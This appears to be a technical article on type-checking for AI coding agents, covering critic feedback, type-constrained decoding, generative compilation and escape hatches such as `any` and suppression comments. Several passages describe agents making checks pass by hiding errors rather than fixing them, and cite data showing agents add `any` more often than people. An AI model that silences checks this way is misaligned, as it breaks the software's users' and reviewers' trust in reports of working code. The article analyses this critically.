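const values: readonly string[] = Object.values(MAILBOX_LABEL_IDS)
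values.includes(labelID)
```

TypeScript typed the list as containing only built-in IDs, so it rejected the code that searched the list for an arbitrary string. The agent fixed the return value on its next turn but left the search alone. During turns 43 to 45, it looked through the file that defines the IDs, and another compiler run still showed the search error. The critic then pointed to that error and suggested treating the list's items as ordinary strings. The agent made the change on turn 46, and on turn 47 the compiler reported no errors in that file.

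The agent might have returned to the error without help. It had failed the task in all three runs without a critic, but other mistakes may have caused those failures, since the critic corrected several in this run. One was a line that looked for the label among the mailboxes' names (`INBOX`) instead of their IDs (`"0"`). The compiler would have accepted that line once the agent had imported the list properly, because the line used JavaScript's `in` operator, which can look for any string among an object's property names.

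Mei and colleagues also compared the kinds of notes critics sent. Notes explaining how to interpret an error were the least likely to lead to an edit or a resolved problem. Three of the four models did slightly worse than expected on tasks where the first note was of this kind, while all four did better after notes about a specific change to the code. Critics may have sent explanations mostly when an agent was already stuck, so this doesn't prove that explanations are useless, but it is a reason to doubt that longer error messages alone will keep an agent from going wrong.

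A simpler safeguard is to keep a list of the errors and remove each one only when the checker stops reporting it. Opera does something similar by recording separately whether the agent acted on a note and whether the problem is gone. Type errors don't need a second model for this, since the checker's next report shows whether each error remains.

The project also had 31 type errors in other files when the agent finished. The agent read only the checker's output for its own file, which is quick but can miss errors that a change causes elsewhere. For example, if the agent had changed what the function accepts, the new errors would have been in the files that call the function. A report saved before the agent starts can be compared with later ones to separate new errors from old ones across the whole project.

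### What still needed fixing after the loop

Errors that an agent corrects during a session don't appear in the project's commit history, which shows only the errors that the loop missed. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, the July 2026 case study of a company that switched models, gives some idea of those missed errors. One developer used Claude Opus for 28 days and then GLM, a weaker model, for another 28. The table shows how many of the commits in each language were fixes.

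| | TypeScript | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 20 of 48 (41.7%) | 46 of 95 (48.4%) |
| GLM | 50 of 79 (63.3%) | 198 of 228 (86.8%) |

The paper credits TypeScript's compiler with the lower rates in TypeScript, but adds that the gap between the languages isn't significant in either period. That is right for Opus (p = .44), but a standard test on the published counts for GLM gives p < .001. The test assumes that commits are independent, which these weren't. The developer made as many as 58 fixes in a row with GLM, many of which could stem from a single persistent problem. The larger gap with GLM is therefore worth noticing, but it is less certain than the p-value suggests.

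A bigger problem for the explanation is that the company also ran a type checker, mypy, on the Python code before every push to the shared repository. The study therefore doesn't compare checked code with unchecked code.

The study counted fixes using keywords in commit messages, as the GitHub comparison of languages did. The first author checked the labels, but he was also the developer whose work the study measured.

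The study's classification of the fixes is more informative about the loop. Only 2 of the 113 fixes with Opus (1.8%) were for syntax or type errors, compared with 20 of 275 with GLM (7.3%). Logic mistakes accounted for 54% of the fixes with Opus and 71% with GLM. The low shares of type errors are compatible with the 94% figure, which describes programs that failed to compile on the first attempt. By the time an agent has run the checker and the developer has pushed the code, most of the type errors should be gone. With a strong model, few later fixes should involve types, even if many first drafts had type errors.

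### Checking an action before it runs

Some agents also act by writing code. The model writes a short program that searches, calls tools or changes records, rather than choosing one tool at a time, and the agent runs it immediately. A type error is more serious here because the program may already have changed something by the time it reaches the faulty line.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, address this with a system for Scala. The programmer writes `agent[Int]("subtract 50 and return the new balance")`, where `Int` means that the result must be a whole number. When the program reaches this call, it sends the model the request, the expected type, the surrounding code and a list of the available variables. The model writes Scala code, which the compiler checks as if a programmer had written it at that point. Suppose the balance is 100 and the model writes:

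```scala
balance -= 50
s"remaining: $balance"
```

The second line produces text, so the compiler rejects the whole program and the balance stays at 100. Without the check, the first line would already have subtracted 50, and a second attempt might subtract another 50. LACUNA sends the compiler's errors back to the model and asks for new code, up to a set number of times. If every attempt fails, the surrounding program receives the final errors and can do something else.

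The limit on attempts matters because some requests have no valid answer. For instance, if the code isn't allowed to use the network, no repair will let it download a file. An ordinary coding agent can likewise be given a type that no code can satisfy. It should be able to stop and report the problem, since an agent that must reach zero errors may do so by hiding them.

Zhao and colleagues tried LACUNA with DeepSeek V4 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions. The compiler rejected 8.6% of the programs the model wrote. Two-thirds of the questions needed no retries, and the average question needed 0.7. In simulated customer service for a shop, where the code also had to handle earlier messages and company policy, the compiler rejected 22.4% of the programs and each task needed about seven retries.

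The customer-service results don't support using LACUNA to get more tasks right. Across four sets of tasks, one model solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. The paper describes these results as on par, but the gap is about 55 of 392 tasks. A weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% with ordinary tool calls.

The type check may not be the cause, because writing a Scala program is harder in other ways than filling in a tool's arguments. Testing this would require running the same agent with the check turned off. The researchers say the check doesn't reduce accuracy, but they don't report that comparison.

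The check guarantees that a program the compiler rejects changes nothing, but an accepted program can still subtract 500 instead of 50, or fail halfway because a server doesn't respond. LACUNA can also use types to restrict which files and tools the code may reach. This limits the damage from a mistake but doesn't prevent mistakes with the tools the code is allowed to use.

### What each check costs

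An agent may run the checker dozens of times in a session, so a slow checker delays the rest of its work. In March 2025, Microsoft announced a faster TypeScript compiler, rewritten in Go to run as native machine code. In Microsoft's own measurements, the new version compiled the 1.5 million lines of the Visual Studio Code editor in 7.5 seconds, compared with 77.8 for the old one. An agent that ran 20 full checks on a project of that size would wait two and a half minutes instead of 26. On a small project, both versions may be fast enough that the difference hardly matters.

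Newer Python checkers, including Meta's Pyrefly and Astral's ty, are written in Rust and designed for speed. But checkers don't always report the same errors, so an agent that uses a fast one while it works can finish with a clean report and then fail the team's mypy check. The agent should therefore run the team's official check once before it submits the change.

Checking less often also saves time. If an agent is renaming a function that ten files use, a check after the first file will report errors that the next nine edits would fix, so it makes more sense to check after the whole change. TypeScript and mypy can reuse results from the previous run, which helps when most of the project hasn't changed.

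Error messages add few tokens unless one mistake causes hundreds of errors. The extra request to the model usually costs more, because the agent resends the whole session each time. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, the average request to Opus contained about 480,000 tokens. Anthropic charges much less for text it has recently processed, but the average request still cost about 28 cents, including about 24 cents for text from earlier in the session.

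An agent that uses one request to repair the code and another to run the checker would therefore spend about 55 cents on each round, the same as 33 seconds of an engineer's time at $60 an hour. If the software that runs the agent checks the code automatically after each set of edits, the agent needs one fewer request per round. Starting a new session for each task also lowers the cost, because each request sends less text. In a short session like Endoh's, where a whole Python program cost 38 cents, each round costs far less.

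The most serious cost comes from repairs that silence an error without fixing it. One of GLM's mistakes in the case study shows how similar the two can look. The model wrote Python code that called a server, which returned a dictionary for one kind of request and a list for another. mypy rejected the code because it didn't allow for both, and the developer's fix was to declare the two possibilities:

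```python
result: dict | list = await client.request(token, payload)
```

Writing `result: Any` would also have removed the error, but mypy would then accept later code that uses a dictionary-only operation on `result` without first checking that it is a dictionary. With `dict | list`, mypy will report that code. Both repairs produce a clean report, so the agent should also have to show which escape hatches, such as `Any`, it added.

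## Ruling out ill-typed code during generation

An agent that repairs type errors after writing the code can also hide them. In type-constrained decoding, a filter checks each token as the model proposes it and rejects any that would make a type error unavoidable. In the main test, compile errors fell by about half or more, but the share of programs that passed their tests rose by only 2 to 8 percentage points. When other researchers applied the same filter to every program, fewer programs passed.

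Earlier systems restricted models in narrower ways. Synchromesh (2022) used a database's column names to guide a model writing queries. According to *PackMonitor* (2026), monitor-guided decoding (2023) analyzes a whole project to keep a model from using operations that don't exist there. It uses type information only where the code names a member of an object, such as `discount_rate` in `customer.discount_rate`. Other systems enforced only a language's grammar, which prevents few compile errors because most are type errors. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* extended type checking to whole functions, for part of TypeScript.

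### Which partial programs to keep

An ordinary type checker can't act as the filter, because it judges finished programs. It would report an error in `let n: number = te`, although the model may be about to complete the line as `text.length;`. The filter has to establish whether any continuation would make the program well-typed. If L is the set of well-typed programs, the partial programs worth keeping form its *prefix language*:

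Lᵖ = { s : there is some s′ such that s followed by s′ is in L }

The continuation s′ can be empty, so finished programs belong to the prefix language too. Generation then works like this:

1. The model computes a probability for every possible next token.
2. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities.
3. The filter adds the token to the program so far and checks whether the result is in the prefix language. If the token is the marker that ends the output, the program must already be complete and well-typed.
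4. If the token passes, the software keeps it and returns to step 1. If not, it sets that token's probability to zero, scales up the others so that they again add up to 1, and repeats step 2.

After rejecting a token, the software draws and checks another without running the model again. It always finds an acceptable token, because the program so far has at least one valid continuation and the model's vocabulary includes all the common single characters. It seldom needs more than one draw. With the smallest Gemma model, 99.4% of tokens passed on the first. Earlier systems checked the whole vocabulary before each draw, and when the researchers tried that with their type filter, every exercise ran past the five-minute limit.

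### The automaton and the type search

The filter is an automaton that reads text one character at a time and keeps a set of states, each representing one way of interpreting the text so far. After `let n: number = te`, one state might represent the start of a variable called `text` and another the start of one called `tens`. The states also record which variables exist, what types they have, and what type the current expression must end up with. If the next character fits none of the current states, the filter rejects the token.

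Automata can get into states from which no valid text can follow. The researchers built theirs as a *prefix automaton*, which never does. It has the *prefix property*:

for every text s and every state q in γ(I, s), there is some s′ such that γ(q, s′) contains a state in F

Here, I is the set of starting states, F is the set of states in which the program is complete, and γ(I, s) is the set of states the automaton can be in after reading s. In words, every state the automaton can reach has a path to a complete program, so the filter only needs to check that γ(I, s) contains at least one state.

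This property is hard to maintain inside expressions, because an expression of the wrong type can often be turned into one of the right type. If the code needs a number and the model has written the name of a string, adding `.length` would still produce a number. To check whether the right type can still be reached, the filter searches a graph of types in which each arrow is an operation that leads from one type to another, such as reading a member, calling a function or applying an operator.

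The search starts from the types that the unfinished code could have. It follows one chain of arrows to its end before trying another, and marks each type it visits so that it doesn't explore the same type twice. If it reaches the required type, the filter keeps the token. The search can ignore function arguments because simple values such as `0` or `""` can fill them in.

Some graphs are infinite. For example, TypeScript functions have a `valueOf` member that returns the function itself, so a function leads to a function that returns a function, and so on. The search therefore skips any type more deeply nested than both the current type and the required one, unless it contains a basic type the search hasn't reached yet.

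### One declaration, token by token

Suppose a function receives a string called `text`, and the model has written `let n: number =`. To keep the graph small, suppose also that the code can do nothing with a function except call it, and that strings have only three members: `length`, a number; `trim`, a function that returns a string; and `print`, a function that returns nothing.

| Expression so far | Proposed token | Can it still become a number? | Result |
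|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | `text` | Yes, as `text.length` | Keep |
| `text` | `;` | No, the expression would end as a string | Reject |
| `text` | `.` | Yes, through `length` or `trim` | Keep |
| `text.` | `size` | No, no member's name starts this way | Reject |
| `text.` | `print` | No, calling it returns nothing, which has no operations | Reject |
| `text.` | `tr` | Yes, `tr` can become `trim`, and `trim().length` is a number | Keep |
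| `text.tr` | `im` | Yes, for the same reason | Keep |
| `text.trim` | `;` | No, the expression would end as a function | Reject |
| `text.trim` | `()` | Yes, the result is a string, which has a `length` | Keep |
| `text.trim()` | `.length` | It is a number now | Keep |
| `text.trim().length` | `;` | It ends as a number | Keep |

The finished line, `let n: number = text.trim().length;`, is well-typed, but if the task was to turn the text "42" into the number 42, it is wrong, because it gives 2. The right code was `Number(text)`. The model could no longer write that once the software had kept `text` as the first token, because this method never changes earlier tokens.

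The filter excludes even less in real TypeScript, where strings have many more members. For example, the type checker accepts `text.startsWith("4").toString().length` as a number, although it only counts the letters in "true" or "false".

### What the proof covers

The paper proves that its automaton accepts only well-typed programs in a small language modeled on TypeScript, which has numbers, text, true-or-false values, functions and if statements. The proof first shows that whenever the search finds that a type is reachable, some sequence of operations produces it, so any expression the automaton accepts has the type it needs. It then extends this result to statements and whole programs.

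"Soundness" in the paper refers to this property of the filter. TypeScript's type system is itself unsound, so a program the filter accepts can still produce values that contradict its types.

The researchers did not extend the proof to the larger part of TypeScript that they used in their experiments. Instead, they wrote about 400 unit tests and compared the filter with the official compiler. The filter seems reliable. When Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) generated tens of thousands of programs with it for *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, only 0.69% were invalid for reasons other than running out of time or tokens.

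A bigger problem is that the model may never write a well-typed ending, even though the prefix property means that one always exists. In one of the 2025 paper's examples, CodeLlama generated `.sort` on a number. The filter rejected this, so the model wrote `.toString` instead and then kept adding text operations to the same line without finishing it.

The filter also isn't *complete*, which means that it rejects some code that TypeScript accepts. It doesn't support classes or types that the programmer defines, most imports, or calls to a function that appears later in the file. It also demands some annotations that TypeScript would let a programmer omit, because the models' code often failed to compile without them. Researchers can add missing features, but they can't remove every gap. Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, note that for a rich type system,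 no algorithm can decide in every case whether a partial program has a valid ending. (Mündler-Sasahara is also the lead author of the 2025 paper.)

### Fewer compile errors, but few more correct programs

The 2025 paper reports tests of the filter on the six open-weight models described earlier. The tests used 159 TypeScript exercises from the HumanEval collection and 384 from MBPP. The models wrote functions from descriptions, translated Python functions into TypeScript, and repaired programs that had failed to compile. The table gives averages and totals for the six models, calculated from the published results.

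| Task | Exercises | Fall in compile errors | Passed tests without the filter | Passed tests with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write from a description | HumanEval | 68% | 57.5% | 59.3% |
| Write from a description | MBPP | 53% | 60.1% | 61.9% |
| Translate from Python | HumanEval | at least 55% for each model | 75.0% | 77.9% |
| Translate from Python | MBPP | 47% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| Repair | HumanEval | 56% | 34.1% | 41.0% |
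| Repair | MBPP | 50% | 29.0% | 37.2% |

For repair, the paper reports an average relative improvement of 37%, but the starting points were low. The smallest Gemma model, for instance, went from 12.1% to 22.6% on MBPP, an 87% relative improvement. The average absolute gain was 7 to 8 percentage points.

When models wrote functions from a description, the type filter cut compile errors from 540 to 211. The filter therefore works as intended, and the smaller gain in correctness has other causes.

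Only 9% of the attempts failed to compile without the filter, so making every one of them correct would have raised the pass rate by 9 percentage points. With the filter, 329 more programs compiled. Judging by the published pass rates, about 114 of these (35%) also passed their tests, compared with 64% of the programs that compiled without it. This difference isn't surprising, because a model that makes a type error is often getting the whole problem wrong, and rejecting a token doesn't correct that.

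When the model was stronger, a larger share of the additional programs that compiled because of the filter were correct. The filter got 21 more of Qwen2.5's programs to compile, and 15 of them were correct. It got 99 more of the smallest Gemma model's programs to compile, and about 15 of them were correct.

Some of the corrections were useful. In one exercise, DeepSeek Coder wrote a loop to find a number's largest divisor, but the function returned nothing if the loop found none. The filter blocked the function from ending there, so the model added `return 1`. In another, a model called `split()` with no argument, which works in Python but not in TypeScript, and the filter forced it to add an argument.

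The filter also slowed generation. The median time for each HumanEval exercise rose by 20% to 41%, depending on the model, and the increase on MBPP was about 50% on average. Because the functions are short, this added a few seconds to each. The researchers wrote the filter in Python and hadn't optimized it, so a faster version is possible.

### What happens when the filter is always on

The test behind these results favored the filter. The filter supports only part of TypeScript, so the researchers estimated what a filter for the whole language would achieve. They first let each model write its program without the filter, then used the filter to regenerate only the programs that failed to compile. This meant the filter couldn't break a correct program, so the pass rate could only stay the same or rise. The paper doesn't report how many of the failed programs would have passed after a second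 attempt without the filter.

Biagiola and colleagues applied the same filter to the same six models, filtering every program from the first token. They ran each HumanEval exercise ten times at each of three *temperatures*, settings that control how randomly a model chooses tokens. The table compares the two papers' HumanEval results at a temperature of 1, which both used.

| Model | 2025 paper: no filter | 2025 paper: filter used after a compile failure | 2026 paper: no filter | 2026 paper: filter always on |
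|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1% | 30.2% | 28.5% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6% | 58.3% | 59.2% | 53.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5% | 71.2% | 70.4% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 61.8% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0% | 43.4% | 40.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6% | 81.8% | 81.5% | 74.7% |

*Share of programs that passed their tests*

Every model did worse with the filter always on, although the differences for the smallest Gemma model and CodeLlama weren't significant at this temperature. The share of Qwen2.5's programs that compiled also fell, from 97.2% to 94.2%, partly because the model never finished some of them.

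The main cause appears to be that the filter rejects valid code. Biagiola and colleagues collected 4,231 programs that the smallest Gemma model wrote without the filter and that the TypeScript compiler accepted. The filter would have rejected 982 (23%) of them.

One of these programs counts palindromes, numbers that read the same in both directions. Without the filter, the model called a function `isPalindrome` and defined it further down the file, which TypeScript permits but the filter doesn't. With the filter on, the model wrote `is`, the filter rejected the rest of the name, and the model completed it as `isNaN`, a built-in function that checks whether a value is not a number. It then tried to define the palindrome test in a function called `isN`, which the program never used. The resulting program was well-typed but incorrect. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it reached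 the limit.

Researchers describe this as the filter distorting the model's distribution. Suppose that after `is` the model gives `Palindrome` a probability of 98% and `NaN` 1%, and the filter rejects everything except `NaN`. The software then has to choose `NaN` despite its low probability. A better method would also consider how likely each token is to lead to a good program, and might abandon `is` altogether. Some researchers have proposed sampling methods that reduce this distortion, though Biagiola and colleagues describe these mainly as methods for enforcing grammar.

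An experiment with TOML, a configuration file format, gives the clearest evidence that rejecting valid code causes the harm. TOML's grammar is simple enough for a complete filter, one that never rejects a valid file. With this filter, the smallest Gemma model's share of exactly correct files rose from 31.3% to 48.1%. Qwen2.5 improved only from 40.3% to 41.3%, and a newer model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, stayed at 62.5%.

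The researchers then made the filter incomplete by forbidding the optional space before each equals sign, although files can express the same settings without it. Qwen3-Coder-Next fell from 62.5% to 1.9%, mostly because it ran out of time or tokens, while Qwen2.5 hardly changed. Forbidding comments did no harm, apparently because the models needed them less. The damage therefore depends on whether the filter forbids something the model usually writes, even something that doesn't affect what the program does.

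A model can also be trained to avoid writing code that the filter can't accept. Biagiola and colleagues did this with two of the models, rewarding them whenever their code passed the filter. Qwen2.5's pass rate on HumanEval with the filter on rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, but it still scored 82.0% with the filter off. After training, the smallest Gemma model did about equally well with and without the filter, mainly because it had become worse without it. The reward didn't depend on whether the code was correct, and some of the training exercises were also in the test, so training looks like a poor substitute for a better filter.

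The two papers are compatible. A team would do best to let the model write freely and turn this filter on only after a compile failure, as the 2025 paper did. The repair results suggest that the filter also helps when the model has the compiler's error message. However, those models had only one attempt at a repair, and an agent could try again.

### Satisfying the filter with `any`

A model could satisfy a type filter without solving the type problem by using an escape hatch such as a cast to `any`. In the earlier example, `let n: number = text as any;` passes the type check and still stores a string in `n`. The 2025 filter's list of supported TypeScript features includes type assertions, with `"hello" as any` as the example. The filter therefore allows `any`, and it guarantees no more than TypeScript does when casts are permitted.

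The fall in compile errors may include some programs that compile only because of a cast, and the paper doesn't report how often models used one. The tests would have caught some of the bad cases, and the gain in pass rates shows that many of the corrections were real. The researchers also left out six MBPP exercises whose function signatures used `any`, because they considered those types too broad.

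In principle, the fix is simple. A filter accepts only the constructs built into it, so leaving out `as any` would keep it out of every generated program. This would make the filter less complete, though, and the experiment with spaces shows how badly a model can perform when it can't write something it usually writes. Such a filter would need its own test of functional correctness.

Even without `any`, a model can satisfy the types with a value unrelated to the task. The proof relies on the fact that a simple value such as `0` can always complete a function that must return a number. `return 1` was a sensible ending for the divisor function, but it would have passed the filter in any function that returns a number.

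### Access, languages and harder tasks

The method needs control over how the software chooses tokens. Companies that sell access to closed models generally return only the chosen tokens, so a team using one in its coding agent can't add its own filter. The 2025 paper proposes that the companies could run the filter themselves, as they already do to guarantee output in JSON, a common data format. But a type filter is harder to provide because it must handle a whole programming language and the customer's existing code, while JSON has a small, fixed grammar.

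Each language also needs its own filter. The one for TypeScript took more than 11,000 lines of Python, compared with more than 427,000 lines for the official compiler, and still leaves out features that most projects use. *ChopChop* (2025) tries to reduce this work with a general framework that lets programmers define the constraints the output must satisfy. Type safety was one of its two test cases. With the framework, output satisfied the constraints more often than with grammar rules alone, and running time increased little.

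Another weakness is that the exercises were short, self-contained functions and the models are now old. Newer models make fewer type errors in popular languages, so they have less to gain from a filter. A filter might therefore be most useful for languages such as Haskell, which GPT-5 still had trouble with, but it is harder to build one for their type systems.

### Building the program from typing rules

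Another objection is that rejecting tokens doesn't teach the model anything about types. *TyFLow* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Java function that should return the first odd number in a list. CodeT5, a small model, tried to return a variable that didn't exist. With constrained decoding, it returned something else that was well-typed but wrong. The right expression relied on a Java rule for converting one kind of integer to another, and the researchers suggest the model gave that expression a low probability because it hadn't learned the rule.

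In their system, the model doesn't write text. It chooses typing rules one at a time, and the rules determine the program. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns its true-or-false input unchanged, and apply it to `true`:

1. The model chooses the rule for calling a function. The program now has two blanks, one for the function and one for its argument, and the argument must have the type that the function takes.
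2. For the first blank, it chooses the rule for defining a function, which leaves the function's body blank.
3. For the body, it chooses the rule for using a variable and picks the function's own input, `x`.
4. It fills the remaining blank with `true`.

The model's input at each step includes the type required in the blank and the variables available there, so the model doesn't have to find them in the earlier code. The sequence of choices is also a proof that the program is well-typed. Software can convert existing programs into such sequences for training, and convert the model's sequences back into ordinary code.

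Huang and colleagues report that this eliminated type errors, at least under the typing rules they implemented, and substantially increased the number of programs that passed all their tests. They say that having the model write the program and the proof separately didn't work satisfactorily. This supports their view that the typing choices help because they are next to the code they apply to.

However, a team can't add TyFlow to a model it already uses. Someone has to write out the language's typing rules and train a specially designed model to produce these sequences. Current coding models get much of their ability from training on huge amounts of ordinary text and code, and it isn't clear how much of that ability would carry over.

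### Running the compiler on unfinished code

Generative compilation, the 2026 successor to the original filter, avoids most of these problems by using the ordinary compiler. While the model is writing, separate software closes any open brackets in the unfinished program, puts placeholders where code is missing, and gives the result to the compiler. If the compiler reports an error, the software stops the model and restarts it with the partial program and the error message.

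Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues built generative compilation for Rust. In their example, a function stores a reference to the first part of a message, deletes that part from the message, and then uses the reference. Rust forbids changing a value while a reference to it is still in use. A token filter would detect the error only when the model used the reference, and it couldn't undo the earlier line that caused it. Generative compilation detects the error at the same point, about four and a half lines before the end of the function, but the model can then go back and store a copy instead of a reference.

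A token filter must reject every partial program that can't be completed into a valid one, because the model can't go back and change it. This system lets the model revise its code, so a missed error does little harm because a later check will find it, while a false alarm would make the model discard good code. The researchers therefore designed the system never to reject a partial program that can still be completed into a valid one. They have a computer-checked proof of this for a small version of Rust, but only informal arguments for the full language.

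This design also handles calls to functions defined later in the file. Until the program is complete, the software ignores errors that later code could resolve. The `isPalindrome` program would therefore have caused no trouble in Rust.

The system only needs to read the model's output as it arrives, so it works with closed models. The researchers tested it with seven models, some of them closed, on two tasks involving whole projects, translating C code to Rust and using libraries whose interfaces had recently changed. For most combinations of model and task, it reduced compile errors and increased functional correctness compared with running the compiler only after the model had finished.

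For a team that uses coding agents, this is better evidence than the results on short exercises, because the comparison is with something agents already do. But the researchers chose tasks that would make heavy use of compiler feedback, so the benefit is probably smaller where models rarely make compile errors. Each interruption also starts another request to the model, which can be expensive late in a long session. For TypeScript and Python, someone would first have to build the software that completes the unfinished code. Even then, a check that relies on the ordinary type checker would accept `any` wherever that checker does.

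## Finding and limiting Any, casts and suppressed errors

Type checkers accept Any, casts and suppressed errors by design, so a team that wants to limit them has to look for them separately. A text search finds most of them. Deciding which are justified is harder, and so is stopping an agent from replacing a forbidden one with another that has the same effect.

### What each escape hatch switches off

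| Escape hatch | TypeScript | Python | What it switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown type | `any` | `Any`, or no annotations at all under mypy's default settings | Nearly every check on the value and on whatever the program derives from it |
| Cast | `value as Customer` | `cast(Customer, value)` | The check that the value is a customer |
| Non-null assertion | `value!` | None, but a cast can do the same | The check that the value is present |
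| Comment on one line | `@ts-ignore`, `@ts-expect-error` | `# type: ignore`, `# pyright: ignore` | Errors on that line (in TypeScript, on the next one) |
| Comment for a file | `@ts-nocheck` | `# mypy: ignore-errors` | All type errors in the file |
| Project settings | `"strict": false` | `ignore_errors = true` | Some or all checks in many files |

None of these does anything when the program runs. The TypeScript compiler leaves them out of the JavaScript it produces, and Python's `cast` returns the value unchanged. A value of the wrong type is therefore not caught at that point, and the program may fail much later in a different file.

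A cast disables less checking than `any` does, because the checker still reports later uses of the value that its new type doesn't allow. TypeScript also rejects casts between unrelated types, such as text and numbers. Programmers get past this by casting twice, first to `unknown` or `any` and then to the type they want.

Suppression comments vary in how much they hide. In Python, `# type: ignore[arg-type]` hides one kind of error on one line. TypeScript's `@ts-ignore` hides every error on the next line, including any introduced later. `@ts-expect-error` does too, but the compiler reports an error when the comment is no longer needed.

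The nearest equivalents in Java and Rust usually fail sooner. Java checks most casts as the program runs and throws an exception if the value has the wrong type. It can't check at run time that a list contains only text, so the compiler gives a warning, which `@SuppressWarnings("unchecked")` hides. Rust's closest match to a non-null assertion is `unwrap()`, which by default stops the current thread if the value is missing. Rust's `unsafe` blocks are more dangerous because they allow operations that the compiler can't verify, such as treating the bytes of one type as another.

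Java comments can't make the compiler accept a type error, but they can hide warnings from other tools. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that fixes or suppresses warnings from SonarQube, a code-analysis tool. The agent's developers tell the model to prefer `//NOSONAR`, which covers a single line, over an annotation on a whole method or class, because the annotation could hide warnings in code added later.

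### One error repaired three ways

This TypeScript function looks up a customer and applies that customer's discount:

```typescript
type Customer = { name: string; discountPercent: number }
const customers = new Map<string, Customer>()

function priceFor(id: string, price: number): number {
  const customer = customers.get(id)
  return price - price * customer.discountPercent / 100
}
```

With strict null checking, the compiler reports that `customer` may be `undefined`, because the lookup finds nothing if the ID is unknown. An agent could remove the error in any of these ways:

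```typescript
// 1. Cast to any
const customer = customers.get(id) as any

// 2. Non-null assertion
const customer = customers.get(id)!

// 3. Handle the missing case
const customer = customers.get(id)
if (customer === undefined) return price
```

| Repair | Known customer with a 25% discount, price 8000 | Unknown customer, price 8000 | Somebody later renames `discountPercent` everywhere except in this function |
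|---|---|---|---|
| Cast to `any` | 6000 | The program throws an error | Compiles, and returns `NaN` ("not a number") for known customers |
| Non-null assertion | 6000 | The program throws an error | The compiler reports the old name |
| Missing case handled | 6000 | 8000 | The compiler reports the old name |

The first two repairs produce the same JavaScript as the faulty original, so the fault remains. The cast to `any` also disables a check that would have caught a later mistake.

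The third repair is the only one that changes what the program does, but it may still be wrong. If every ID should belong to a customer, charging full price hides a fault somewhere else, and it would be better for the program to stop with a clear error message. The compiler accepts either choice. An agent can also make the program charge full price less visibly by writing `customer?.discountPercent ?? 0`. This uses a discount of zero if the customer is missing, and a search for escape hatches won't find it.

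### How often agents add `any`

Lee and colleagues compared pull requests by agents and people, using AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. To find the ones about types, they first used a pattern search to select changes to TypeScript files that either included type-related code or had descriptions containing words such as "generic" or "any". They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check whether each pull request was about types, and a second GPT-4o agent to review the decision. This left 545 pull requests by agents and 269 by people.

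Agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per pull request, compared with 0.24 for people. The difference was statistically significant but, at 0.32 standard deviations (Cohen's d), fairly small relative to the variation among pull requests.

That implies a standard deviation of about six, so the number of additions must have varied widely. The mean would be about the same if 59 of the agents' pull requests had added 20 each and the rest none. The paper describes agents as nine times more likely to introduce `any`, but its figures show only that they added nine times as many on average. It doesn't report how many pull requests added at least one.

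The counts are per pull request, apparently with no adjustment for length. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) gives median sizes for AIDev pull requests in general: 52 changed lines for people, 61 for Devin, 63 for Codex, 76 for Copilot, 96 for Cursor and 495 for Claude Code. At 0.24 uses of `any` per 52 lines, a median Claude Code pull request would contain about 2.3 uses and a median Devin one about 0.3. Length could explain a gap like this for Claude Code, but not for Devin or Codex unless their type-related pull requests were unusually long.

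Kraishan found that Claude Code's pull requests were about twice as likely as people's to contain a pattern suggesting a security flaw (9.5% compared with 4.6%). But the difference in the number of such patterns per added line was negligible.

The selection process is another weakness. Lee and colleagues checked each stage on 50 pull requests that two researchers had labeled by hand. The pattern search found 85% of the relevant ones. GPT-4o made no mistakes, but a sample of 50 is so small that this result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. Because the filter selected pull requests about types, including those that replaced `any` with something more specific, the averages don't apply to ordinary changes.

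The count for people may also be too low. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports that AIDev lacked detailed commit data for human pull requests, so the changes had to be downloaded from GitHub. Lee and colleagues don't explain how they obtained this data. If some of it was missing, people would appear to add fewer uses of `any` than they did.

Comparing additions of `any` with removals accounts for the length of pull requests, since a longer one has more room for both. Cursor added 2.46 uses of `any` for each one it removed, and Codex added 2.34. Copilot removed more than it added. This may reflect the tasks people gave it, since *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) classified 42% of Copilot's pull requests in popular projects as bug fixes, compared with 27% of people's.

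Agents probably add `any` more readily than people do, since Lee and colleagues also found more casts and non-null assertions in agents' pull requests. The ninefold difference is much less certain, and it isn't a reliable basis for predicting what a team's own agents will do.

### Whether reviewers let it through

Lee and colleagues also report that projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and only 25.3% of people's. They suggest that reviewers may be letting type problems through. The rejection rates suggest something else:

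| Pull requests | Accepted | Rejected | Neither | Accepted, among those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, about types | 45.8% | 42.6% | 11.6% | 52% |
| People, about types | 25.3% | 2.6% | 72.1% | 91% |
| People, AIDev generally | 76.8% | 16.1% | 7.1% | 83% |

*The last two columns are calculated from the published rates. The bottom row comes from *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*.*

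People did much better among the pull requests that somebody had decided. The 72% of their type-related pull requests with no decision is suspicious, because the figure for people in AIDev generally is 7%. The data is probably missing many outcomes, though projects could instead be leaving people's type-related changes open far more often than their other changes.

Other comparisons also favor people. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 91.0% of human pull requests and 83.8% of those by agents. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that five projects accepted 80% of human pull requests meant to improve performance and 41% of those by agents. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counted 6,774 merged and 4,274 rejected among closed AIDev pull requests by agents, an acceptance rate of 61%.

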